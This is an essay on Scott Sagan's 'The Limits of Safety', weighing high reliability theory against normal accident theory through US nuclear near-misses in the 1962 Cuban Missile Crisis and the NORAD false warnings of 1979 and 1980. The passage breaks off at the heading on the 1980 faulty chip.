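# Scott Sagan's Near-Miss Cases in "The Limits of Safety": The Cuban Missile Crisis and the NORAD False Alarms

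## What Sagan set out to test, and the records he used

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety: Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Scott Sagan examines the US nuclear forces of the Cold War and asks whether a well-run organization can keep a hazardous technology from ever causing a catastrophe. Sagan, who teaches at Stanford University, had previously worked in the Pentagon as an aide to the director of the Joint Chiefs of Staff organization, according to *Nuclear Risk*, a web page from CISAC, the Stanford center he belongs to.

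Most of Sagan's cases come from two periods. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States put its nuclear forces on high alert while pressing the Soviet Union to withdraw the missiles it was installing in Cuba. In 1979 and 1980, American warning computers falsely showed Soviet missile attacks. Sagan also studies the 1968 crash at Thule, Greenland, of a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber assigned to watch over a missile-warning radar.

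When Sagan wrote *The Limits of Safety*, no US nuclear weapon had ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and no false warning or unauthorized act had started a war. Sagan disputed the inference from this record that nuclear arsenals could serve as a secure deterrent for the foreseeable future. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1 percent each year, independent of earlier years, the chance of getting through 45 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 45, or about 64 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would still be about 40 percent. A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous system could produce it with decent luck. To tell whether the system was safe or lucky, Sagan needed another kind of evidence and a theory of what to look for in it.

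### The commands and the alert scale

Two military commands appear in nearly all of the cases. Strategic Air Command (SAC), part of the US Air Force and headquartered near Omaha, Nebraska, ran the nuclear bombers and the land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Navy had the submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A surprise attack could destroy SAC's bombers at their known airfields, so SAC kept some of them armed and ready to take off within about fifteen minutes. For some years it also kept other armed bombers in the air around the clock.

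The warning that would send those crews on their way came from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado that watches for air and missile attack on North America. Its staff collected reports from radars and, in later years, satellites, and had minutes to judge whether an attack was real. They did not control SAC's bombers and missiles, but SAC, the Pentagon and in the end the president would act on their judgment.

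The US military rates its readiness on a scale of defense readiness conditions, or DEFCON, from 5 (peacetime) to 1 (war). Commands can be at different levels at the same time. In October 1962, SAC went to DEFCON 2 while most other US forces went no further than DEFCON 3. When a command moves to a higher state of readiness, it follows a prepared list of actions, such as recalling crews from leave, arming more aircraft and spreading them over more airfields. These steps make the force harder to destroy, but they also put more live weapons in motion, often in arrangements that the crews seldom use.

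Civilian leaders wanted weapons that the military could always use on command but that would never be used by accident or without authorization. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command quoted in Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014), found that these demands clashed, above all in a crisis. A measure that speeds up deliberate use tends to make aberrant use more likely, and a measure that guards against aberrant use tends to slow deliberate use. Near the end of the book, in a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that the problems he found in how the military coped with these demands "were not the product of incompetent organizations." The two theories he tested differ on how far competent organizations can prevent such problems.

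### High reliability theory

High reliability theory is the view that good design and management can make hazardous organizations nearly free of serious accidents. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts recounts that it grew out of research she began with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. The group had noticed that some high-hazard organizations did far better than anyone expected. They first studied the US air traffic control system, the operations of a Californian electric utility, and the peacetime flight operations of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers (Bourrier 2011, *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*).

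Sagan presents the position fairly. In a passage quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*, he says its adherents have no naive faith in human rationality but believe that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties." He sorts their findings into four conditions for safety.

Leaders must put safety first and say so consistently, because safety costs money and output, and people lower down will otherwise economize on it.

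The organization also needs redundancy, meaning duplicate parts and overlapping checks, which can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. If each of two sensors misses an attack one time in a hundred, and they fail independently, both will miss it only one time in ten thousand.

Authority has to be decentralized so that the person who first sees a danger can act on it. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew can stop a landing. Such freedom would be reckless without a strong shared culture, which the theorists think comes from careful recruitment, constant drill and continuous operations. These teach people in different places to respond to a surprise in much the same way.

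The last condition is learning. Organizations correct themselves by trial and error, and where an error would be too dangerous to wait for, they can use simulations and exercises to anticipate it.

### Normal accident theory

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, a view known as normal accident theory. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, no matter who runs it, and not because they are frequent.

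Perrow calls a system complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand as they happen. Two small faults, each harmless alone, may combine into a problem that no manual describes. A system is tightly coupled when its parts affect one another so quickly that there is little room to stop a failure from spreading. Borrie quotes Perrow's phrase for this, "no slack or buffer or give between two items." Either property alone is tolerable. A university, for example, is complex but loosely coupled, so its problems can wait. When a system has both properties, a failure spreads faster than operators can understand it.

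The two properties also call for opposite remedies. Decentralized authority suits a complex system, since only people on the spot can make sense of an odd event. But central control and fixed procedures work better when a system is tightly coupled, because there is no time for discussion and one wrong local move may affect everything else. Perrow thought no organization could fully satisfy both needs.

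He was equally doubtful about redundancy. The calculation above assumed that the two sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that a shared power supply or software error disables both once in a thousand times. The combined failure rate is then about 1 in 900 rather than 1 in 10,000, and adding a third sensor on the same supply hardly helps. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Extra parts also make the system harder to understand, and extra checkers make each checker less careful. Sagan gives an example in "On the Brink", a later review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* for *The American Scholar*. In August 2007, ground crews at an Air Force base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people could have noticed, but each assumed that somebody else had looked.

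Sagan adds politics to Perrow's structural argument. His most compact explanation is in his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz first published in 1995. He argues that a large organization is a collection of groups with different interests. Some of its leaders may care most about safety, while others care about output, the size of their unit or their own promotion. These competing interests help to explain why people build dangerous systems at all, and why they keep adding backups after these stop being useful. A new safety device lets leaders show that they are doing something, and it brings money and staff to whoever runs it.

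The damage to learning is worse. After an accident, senior officers have good reason to blame the operator, because doing so clears them and because firing a person costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about mistakes when they can. The strong culture that high reliability theorists admire can make this worse, since people who are proud of their organization protect its reputation, dismiss critics and sometimes cover up mistakes. The heavy secrecy in nuclear forces makes all of this easier. Where this happens, trial-and-error learning breaks down because nobody with the power to change anything hears about the error.

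### What each theory implies for nuclear forces

Sagan thought a large nuclear arsenal, with its sensors, communications and launch crews, was clearly complex by necessity. It was also tightly coupled by design, because forces that could not react promptly might not survive to retaliate. Perrow's theory therefore implies that serious accidents will happen eventually, though it does not predict when. A high reliability theorist would answer that the same forces had attentive leaders, large budgets, layers of safeguards and highly disciplined crews, which could keep the risk extremely low.

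It is almost impossible to test the two positions' forecasts of catastrophe against a few decades without one. Their disagreement about what happens inside the organization day to day is much more useful for testing them.

| | If high reliability theory is right | If normal accident theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Commanders give up some readiness when safety requires it | Readiness, budgets and careers compete with safety and sometimes win |
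| Backups | Duplicate sensors and safeguards contain a single failure | Backups fail together, hide faults or create new ones |
| Crews | Trained crews keep to safety rules and handle surprises well | Crews improvise around the rules, and drills omit what nobody imagined |
| After an incident | Units report it, and commanders find the cause and fix it | Units hide it or blame an operator, and similar faults return |

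Sagan regards the United States as a tough test for his pessimistic approach. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he argues that because the country is widely thought to have a highly professional military under strong civilian control, problems that turn up there are likely to be worse elsewhere. Craig (2012), in *Testing Organisation Man*, a study of what *The Limits of Safety* means for world politics, argues more strongly that if high reliability theory works anywhere, it should work for US nuclear weapons. Avoiding a nuclear accident had the highest political priority, everyone would suffer from a failure, and the people in charge of the weapons lived under military discipline, apart from the looser habits of civilian life.

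The test is hard only in that respect. Perrow expects trouble in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, so the structure of a nuclear force on alert makes it about as favorable a case for his theory as one could choose. Sagan's design can show whether money, discipline and attention are enough to overcome that structure, but not whether organizations with simpler or slower technology would fail in the same way.

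Some of the researchers whose work Sagan was testing did not see the two bodies of work as rivals. Bourrier notes that Sagan was the first to present them that way, labeling one optimistic and the other pessimistic. La Porte denied that they competed and described the Berkeley research as a follow-up to Perrow's; Perrow disagreed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object instead that the two camps talk past each other because they do not separate reliability from safety. The distinction matters for nuclear weapons because a missile that launches every time its crew turns the keys is perfectly reliable, but that reliability would kill people if the crew acted on a false warning. When SAC's commanders spoke of a reliable force, they usually meant one that would launch when ordered.

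Sagan studied near misses because there had been no accidental war to examine. A near miss is an incident that did no catastrophic harm but could have if one or more other conditions had been different. When he wrote, only a few states had nuclear weapons, and the weapons had existed for only about half a century, a short time in which to observe a rare event. Near misses are more common than disasters, and they leave witnesses. An investigator can also use them to examine each of the four conditions by asking whether the backup caught the fault, what the crew did, and what the command changed afterward. How much a near miss can prove about the disaster that did not follow is disputed.

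### The records

Sagan drew on periodic histories, many of them classified, that the Air Force had its commands and units write about their own activities. He also used other military documents, some of which he obtained through Freedom of Information Act requests, and interviewed people who had served in the forces concerned. He concentrated on the United States partly because far more evidence was available there. Borrie notes that other nuclear states, including Britain, have been even more secretive about their safety records.

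Histories written close to the event are good sources for dates, aircraft, orders and procedures. They are even more useful when an investigator can compare records from different levels of command. If a squadron's history describes an incident that is missing from its headquarters' reports, the gap is evidence about how bad news traveled. Interviews can add what nobody wrote down, such as what a crew believed at the moment of alarm, though a man recalling a night in 1962 after twenty-five years may have embellished the story or forgotten part of it.

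There were probably more incidents than Sagan found. An incident enters the archive only if somebody reported it, and if Sagan is right about the politics of blame, many operators did not report theirs. Some documents are deliberately misleading. He found that in one case from the missile crisis, someone altered the evidence before investigators could pass it up the chain of command. Censors have also withheld some pages.

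Documents written after a failure contain little about the thousands of days on which the same procedures worked. According to Bourrier, Perrow and Sagan relied on such documents, whereas the Berkeley researchers also spent long periods watching people at work. Perrow replied that the Berkeley group had lost its objectivity by getting so close to the people it studied. No researcher could have sat in a SAC command post in October 1962, so fieldwork was impossible for these cases. Without it, Sagan could list failures but not calculate their rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unrecorded or how many opportunities for failure there were.

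Later releases have added detail, but that difficulty remains. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, used the same law to obtain a 2001 history of US efforts to prevent accidental detonations. It quotes a safety official at a nuclear weapons laboratory who thought the public should understand that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known."

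## Incidents in US nuclear operations during the Cuban Missile Crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, as President Kennedy went on television to announce the discovery of the Soviet missiles, US forces around the world went to DEFCON 3. SAC went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October. It built up its airborne patrols until more than sixty B-52s carrying nuclear weapons were in the air at any moment. It also doubled the number of ICBMs on alert, according to Bowlus's *How Vandenberg Became a ‘One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists’*.

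The United States had about 177 ICBMs. The Soviet Union probably had only 20 to 44, according to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, though American officials believed at the time that it had about 75. Soviet leaders therefore had reason to fear that an American first strike could destroy most of their long-range missiles on the ground, and to examine closely any sign of an attack.

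General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, announced DEFCON 2 over an open communications system that the Soviets could hear. Bernstein counts this among the dangerous errors of the crisis. But a missile crewman quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command recalled that Power skipped the usual code because he wanted the Russians to know.

The alert also put nuclear weapons in places where the military had never kept them. The best record is *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, a declassified official history that McMullen, Volan and colleagues, the command's own historians, wrote soon after the events. On 22 October the command sent 161 nuclear-armed interceptors, fighters meant to shoot down bombers, to 16 dispersal bases. It had never before ordered such flights. The operations director of one air division thought the order must be a mistake, because the rules allowed them only at a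 higher state of readiness. The division called headquarters, which told it to go ahead.

### The Atlas test at Vandenberg

SAC used Vandenberg Air Force Base, on the California coast, to test missiles and train crews in peacetime, and it would fire some of the same missiles in a war. When DEFCON 3 took effect, an Atlas ICBM at the base stood ready for a test scheduled for later that week. Crews put nuclear warheads on nine other missiles at the base but left the test vehicle on this one. SAC launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on 26 October. In a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Sagan writes that political leaders in Washington gave no further order for the launch and did not know of it.

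Michael Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk that the Air Force had planned and approved the flight in advance. The launch would therefore go ahead unless somebody decided to stop it, and the people managing the crisis were focused on Cuba. Launches were also common at Vandenberg, which fired around 120 missiles a year at its peak in the early 1960s, or about one every three days. SAC later reported that it had canceled training exercises during the crisis, but Bowlus found a newspaper of 27 October reporting the Air Force's brief announcement of this launch as "routine training."

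Pentagon officials did see the danger of test launches closer to Cuba. According to Sagan, whom Kelly (2012) quotes at length in *Operation Falling Leaves*, a Thor rocket malfunctioned in November 1960 and dropped debris on Cuba, reportedly killing a cow. With that accident in mind, the Pentagon postponed every launch whose path crossed the island, including a Thor due to fly on 24 October. The order did not affect launches from California. Officials had considered what might alarm the forces in Cuba, but apparently not what might alarm Moscow.

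The Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1962, so its commanders could not have seen the launch from space, but an agent near the base might have reported it. Such an agent could have noticed engineers preparing missiles for war with armed escorts and helicopter surveillance. Two days after SAC went to DEFCON 2, he would have seen a missile rise before dawn and could not have told from the ground that it carried no warhead. Bernstein thinks Soviet agents might have taken it for the start of a first strike. However, a single missile flying out over the Pacific is an odd way to begin an attack, and a few minutes of tracking would have shown that it was not one. Sagan writes that nobody knows whether Soviet intelligence noticed the launch.

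Political control of military moves failed as a safeguard in this case because nobody told the White House that a test was due, and no backup inside the US government caught the omission. The launch did no harm because the Soviet Union either missed it or ignored it, and neither was SAC's doing. A failed launch could have been worse, since Atlas missiles often blew up and the Americans might have mistaken an explosion beside nine newly armed missiles for sabotage or an incoming strike.

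Some people have suspected a deliberate provocation, and Krepon leaves open the possibility that the base commander wanted to send the Kremlin a message. No evidence of this has appeared, and no officer ever took credit for it. Sagan told Bowlus that he saw "mindlessness" in the launch, an explanation that fits the schedule better than provocation does. He also found that nobody investigated the launch and that nothing changed afterward. In 2013 and 2022, however, officials delayed test flights from Vandenberg during tensions with North Korea and Russia so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack.

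### The first Minutemen at Malmstrom

The Minuteman was a new solid-fuel ICBM that a crew could launch from an underground control center miles away. In October 1962 the 341st Strategic Missile Wing was preparing the first Minutemen at Malmstrom Air Force Base, Montana. The wing was to have 15 launch control centers and 150 missile sites, but when the crisis began, builders had finished only the first group, Alpha flight.

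Boeing, the contractor, handed Alpha flight over to SAC on 24 October. Hallsell (2022) writes in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* that Boeing's technicians had not finished their tests and "no one was entirely sure this new weapon system would work." Power ordered the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the missiles anyway. In Hallsell's account, Andrus's airmen had to "kluge the system," or improvise a way around its missing parts. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Malmstrom remembers Cuban Missile Crisis*, crews had worked at a frenzied pace on 23 October to install communications. They put the missile at site Alpha 6 on alert first, and four more followed within four days.

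Published accounts disagree about when the first missile was ready. Hallsell, the wing's historian, gives 3:07 p.m. on 27 October. *Wing I*, a page on the wing's history, gives 11:16 a.m. on 26 October. The U.S. Air Force account gives 6:16 p.m., which is 11:16 a.m. in Montana if its author copied Greenwich time from a log, so it may describe the same moment as *Wing I*. The one-day gap between these accounts and Hallsell's might mean that the missile came off alert for repairs and then went back on, or that one date is wrong.

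The kind of alert matters more for safety. According to *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (2016), the missiles' posture "more closely approached emergency combat status than true alert." The U.S. Air Force account likewise describes an "emergency launch capability" run from a single control center, Alpha 1.

That arrangement departed from the Minuteman's main protection against an unauthorized launch. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes the launch procedure at a Minuteman control center that is now a museum. Two officers had to turn their keys together, on switches 12 feet apart, and the missile still would not launch until a second "vote" arrived from another control center or an airborne command post. Two officers who had lost their judgment or believed a false order could not launch by themselves. With only Alpha flight in SAC's hands, Malmstrom had no other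 center to cast the second vote. To let crews launch a missile from Alpha 1 alone, the airmen had to bypass that vote or supply a substitute on the spot.

Hallsell does not describe the rewiring, but Sagan says outright in his published debate with Kenneth Waltz that officers at Malmstrom rigged the launch system so that they could fire their missiles without higher authorization. Someone later altered the evidence in this case. If Sagan is right, only the discipline of the men in the capsule guarded against an unauthorized launch, though nobody has produced evidence that any of them considered one.

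The unfinished testing was a separate problem. SAC worried that an untested missile might not fire on command, but it might also do things its designers never intended, and completing the tests was the way to find out. Power's order reduced the first risk but increased the second, because the wing made its missiles more reliable by removing a safeguard.

High reliability theorists admire crews who can solve an unexpected problem on the spot, and Andrus's men did so within days. Andrus later said he had learned in SAC that there was no weapon system "that professional Airmen could not outsmart," but the system his men outsmarted included the requirement for a second vote. His superiors wanted the missiles and got them, so they had little reason to look closely at how he had met their order. Hallsell writes that the Minuteman's success in the crisis helped persuade Secretary of Defense Robert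 McNamara to authorize a force of 1,000.

The crisis eased on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. A false attack order or a loss of contact with headquarters would have tested the improvised system much harder. At least one Minuteman in Montana was already on alert when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida that same day.

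### The intruder at Duluth

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defense control post in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and shot at it. The post raised a sabotage alarm, and bases across the region sent out armed squads to look for intruders. But at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm. Sagan told Racket in *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that pilots there heard the klaxon for a Soviet attack and started their engines. A commander telephoned Duluth and learned that no attack was under way. According to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, a commander then had to drive onto the runway to block the aircraft.

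The pilots' air division had stopped all exercises when DEFCON 3 began because, as McMullen and colleagues put it, the chance of somebody mistaking a simulated attack for a real one "was too horrible to contemplate." This precaution also made a false alarm more convincing, since the pilots had no reason to take the klaxon for a drill. Volk Field was also poorly equipped. The Air National Guard used it fully only in summer, and the Air Force had to search for enough control tower operators to staff its dispersal bases around the clock.

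The official history confirms the shooting, the regional alarm and the interceptors heading for takeoff, but other parts of the story are much less well documented. Investigators at the time concluded that the intruder was "a large animal — probably a bear." In a skeptical blog post, Beach (2014) repeats rumors that it was a person. Those rumors are weaker evidence than a conclusion reached within months, though the word "probably" suggests that nobody found the animal.

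The location of the near-takeoff is less certain. McMullen and colleagues place it at Duluth, where they write that the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron failed to recognize the alarm signal and sent its F-106s toward the runway, then recalled them before takeoff. The evidence for Volk Field includes Sagan's research and the memory of Dan Barry, a pilot who told the *La Crosse Tribune* in 2009 that he had waited on the tarmac there, as MeatEater reports in *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*. The 11th Squadron was based at Duluth but had moved some of its aircraft to Volk Field on 23 October. Either the two bases made similar mistakes on the same night or one of the accounts has the wrong airfield.

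The aircraft in the bear incident carried nuclear rockets for destroying bombers in the air and could not have attacked the Soviet Union, so headlines about a bear nearly starting a nuclear war exaggerate what they could do. American bombers were in more danger. SAC had just sent eight B-47s to Duluth without warning the airport, and it had other bombers in the air. Air defense units needed SAC's flight routes to tell its bombers from the enemy's, but a change in procedures left their route books incomplete until early November. A pilot who took off believing that war had begun could have met an unidentified bomber in the dark and fired a nuclear weapon at it over the United States.

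A telephone call was enough to prevent that, so one layer of checking worked. The organization also learned from the incident, and Duluth changed its klaxon system so that crews would not confuse the signals again.

### The U-2 over Siberia

On 27 October Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 reconnaissance plane from Alaska toward the North Pole. Michael Dobbs's *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) maps the mission. The Air Force had been making such flights since the late 1950s to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. As with the Atlas launch at Vandenberg, nobody canceled the flight when the crisis began. The northern lights made it hard for Maultsby to steer by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him on his way home.

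Bernstein notes that those American fighters carried nuclear weapons. They were F-102As, and by then most F-102A squadrons had a nuclear air-to-air missile, the GAR-11, as their main weapon. The change made sense against a fleet of Soviet bombers, since one small nuclear explosion could destroy aircraft that an ordinary missile might miss, but much less sense for escorting a lost plane. If a Soviet fighter had attacked, the American pilot might have had to choose between failing to defend the U-2 and using a nuclear weapon near or over Soviet territory.

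The Air Force required guards to patrol in pairs around nuclear-armed interceptors on the ground, but the F-102A had only one seat, so no second person could check the pilot's actions in flight. Political leaders had concentrated on controlling the missiles and bombers that would fight a nuclear war, but arming fighters at DEFCON 3 gave individual pilots control of some nuclear weapons.

Maultsby turned around, the Soviet fighters did not shoot him down, and the two groups of fighters never met. On the same day, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Losing a second plane might have added to the pressure on Kennedy to strike. Soviet commanders could have seen a spy plane over Siberia as the last reconnaissance before an American attack, and Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that they might have taken it for a bomber. Kennedy said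 of the incident, in a remark Sagan quoted to Bowlus, that "there’s always some son of a bitch who doesn’t get the word."

### The radar warning of 28 October

The United States had built its missile-warning radars to face north, toward the Soviet Union, and had nothing that could detect a launch from Cuba. The Air Force improvised a warning system, code-named Falling Leaves, by turning a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, toward the island on 24 October and starting to convert two others, at Laredo, Texas, and Thomasville, Alabama, into backups. Operators expected no more than five minutes between spotting a missile and its impact in the southern United States.

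The first scare came on 26 October, the same day as the Vandenberg launch. A missile appeared on the Moorestown screens, and for a few minutes the crew did not know whose it was. As it moved southeast, they recognized it as an American Titan II on a test flight from Florida. Nobody had arranged to tell the new warning crews about American launches. In the passages Kelly quotes, Sagan credits the Air Force for its response. An officer flew to Florida to explain the problem, the test center agreed to give notice of launches, and there were apparently no more alarms of that kind.

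On the morning of 28 October, Moorestown radar operators mistakenly told NORAD that a nuclear missile was about to strike Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m., according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*. A tape simulating an attack was running when a real satellite came into the radar's view, and together they looked like a launch from Cuba. NORAD confused test data with real data again in 1979.

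The warning went from a radar in New Jersey to NORAD in Colorado. Some retellings wrongly describe a radar in Alabama warning SAC in Colorado, but SAC's headquarters was near Omaha. The Alabama radar, at Thomasville, cannot have been responsible, because McMullen and colleagues record that technicians finished converting it only on 29 October and that it entered service before dawn the next day. The confusion may come partly from a separate false launch that a former Thomasville operator recalled from his time there in a comment on Kelly's article.

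Perrow's theory predicts coincidences like that of the tape and the satellite. The backup radar at Laredo should have helped catch the error, but it did not begin operating until that night. Even a working backup might not have settled the question quickly, because the satellite was a real object. A second radar could also have detected it, and the crew would have needed time to work out its orbit. Laredo also had its own weaknesses, including undertrained contractors and no quick way to test the radar's accuracy.

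The warning lost credibility when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion in Tampa and the crew found the tape. Commanders had little time to act on the warning because the expected impact was only minutes after the report. Kennedy had made any such report more dangerous on 22 October by promising a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union if a nuclear missile was fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere. If the tape had shown several missiles with later impact times, SAC would have had longer to launch its bombers, and NORAD would have had to wait longer to see that no missile had hit.

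## The NORAD false warnings of 1979 and 1980

By 1979 the United States watched for missile launches with satellites and permanent radars instead of depending on hastily converted ones. NORAD's computers inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, combined the data and sent the results to other command posts. Commanders had more time than the Moorestown crew had in 1962, but a fault in one NORAD computer could now put a false attack on screens across the country.

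### How a warning reached the command posts

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the missile warning system after the false warnings of June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that the system relied on two kinds of physical evidence. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars were expected to detect the missile itself minutes later. If something on the ground or in the atmosphere caused a false satellite detection, the radars would have no missile to track. An ICBM needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but an SLBM could arrive sooner and destroy many of the sensors and command posts.

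Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon, and an alternate NMCC at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which were used to detect SLBMs, sent their data directly to all four. The other radars, including the BMEWS radars that would track Soviet ICBMs, sent data only to NORAD, which analyzed everything and sent its results to the other three posts. A SAC officer who saw SLBMs on the NORAD display could therefore check them against direct satellite and radar data. For ICBMs, he had direct data only from the satellites.

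When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers at the four posts conferred by telephone. The lowest level, the Missile Display Conference, was routine. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 such calls between January 1979 and June 1980, about seven a day, for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. They count another 147 held to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the same eighteen months, officers convened four Threat Assessment Conferences, which brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started initial steps to protect the forces. Officers had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the level that included the president.

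Real objects in flight caused two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, wrongly identified a falling rocket body as an SLBM. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at 4 a.m. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the radar indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. The duty officer considered a higher-level call but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. Soviet test launches near the Kuril Islands caused the other conference, on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time. One missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980)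 reports that the call ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. SAC had raised its readiness two minutes before the call began.

The other two conferences were about missiles that existed only in NORAD's computers.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

According to Sagan, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display at 8:50 a.m., and the computers automatically passed it to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The best account from the time is a secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*.

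Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began the procedures for a mass raid. The NMCC convened a Threat Assessment Conference. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the NMCC noticed that the warning data were inconsistent. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming SLBMs, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

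By then aircraft were moving. NORAD launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). They were F-106s, the type of interceptor that had nearly taken off after the bear alarm of 1962. The president's emergency command post, a converted Boeing 747, took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the secretary of defense.

Later accounts differ from Brown's on three points. A headline from the National Security Archive's 2020 posting gives 1,400 ballistic missiles, which need not contradict Brown, whose figure covers only submarine missiles. The headline also says NORAD took eight minutes, where Brown gives less than six, to conclude that "attack was underway." The word "no" was almost certainly left out, since the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no strategic attack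 was underway. The times may differ because Brown measured to the conference's judgment and the other accounts measured to NORAD's formal statement.

The third and most important difference is over whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that commanders activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and ordered no increased alert measures for any nuclear forces. He had a reason to play the incident down, but he was writing in secret to the president and admitted that the fighters and the command post had taken off. Kimball offers no evidence for the wider alert and may have confused this incident with the one in June 1980, when SAC's bomber crews did start their engines.

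### Why NORAD was testing on a live system

Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the regular warning display. The U.S. Space Force says the test was scheduled and was supposed to run on an off-line backup system.

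Nobody established exactly how the test data got into the live warning system. After four months of investigation, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure in the machine that generated and recorded the test messages. In his letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both."

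In December 1979, NORAD officers told Hart that before the false warning they had recommended a separate computer for testing, but that their superiors had refused it for "lack of funds." Afterward the Air Force paid $16 million for a test center outside the mountain, which began operating in September 1980. Hart and Goldwater write that officials approved it in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18.

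The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the 427M program as running five years late. The program involved 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Eight contractors worked on it under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked the Air Force three times, without success, to put the program's managers near Cheyenne Mountain.

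In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had also required NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived. NORAD had to put off 49 missile-warning requirements for lack of capacity, and it was spending nearly $3 million a year to make the standard software work in real time. The computers still had no uninterruptible power supply.

Hart and Goldwater blamed slow federal purchasing rules for the outdated equipment and wanted NORAD exempted from them. The GAO disagreed, finding that the purchase had taken the normal 34 months and that the delay came afterward, while contractors and NORAD staff wrote and tested the software. It attributed the false warnings to faulty procedures and too few software checks. Under either explanation, the operators need not have been careless. Senior officials had given NORAD unsuitable computers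 and no safe place to test them, so its engineers ran tests on the live warning system.

Test data leaked twice more in March 1980, four months after Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March technicians were running simulations on a new PAVE PAWS radar on the West Coast that was not yet in service. The first two runs went well, but in the third the radar's computer classified one simulated missile as real and sent the data to NORAD. The next day, in a test involving a satellite ground station in Australia, test data went out as real because a switch was in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs' memo attributes the error to the operator in Australia. A memo of the same date from the Pentagon's research chief, William Perry, attributes it to an operator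 at Buckley, in Colorado, who gave Australia the wrong instruction.

Officers dealt with both leaks in Missile Display Conferences, and no forces reacted. For the second test, organizers had told every command post 72 hours in advance, lit warning lights at NORAD and kept a telephone line open, so when test data leaked, everyone recognized it at once and the leak did no harm.

### The faulty chip of 1980

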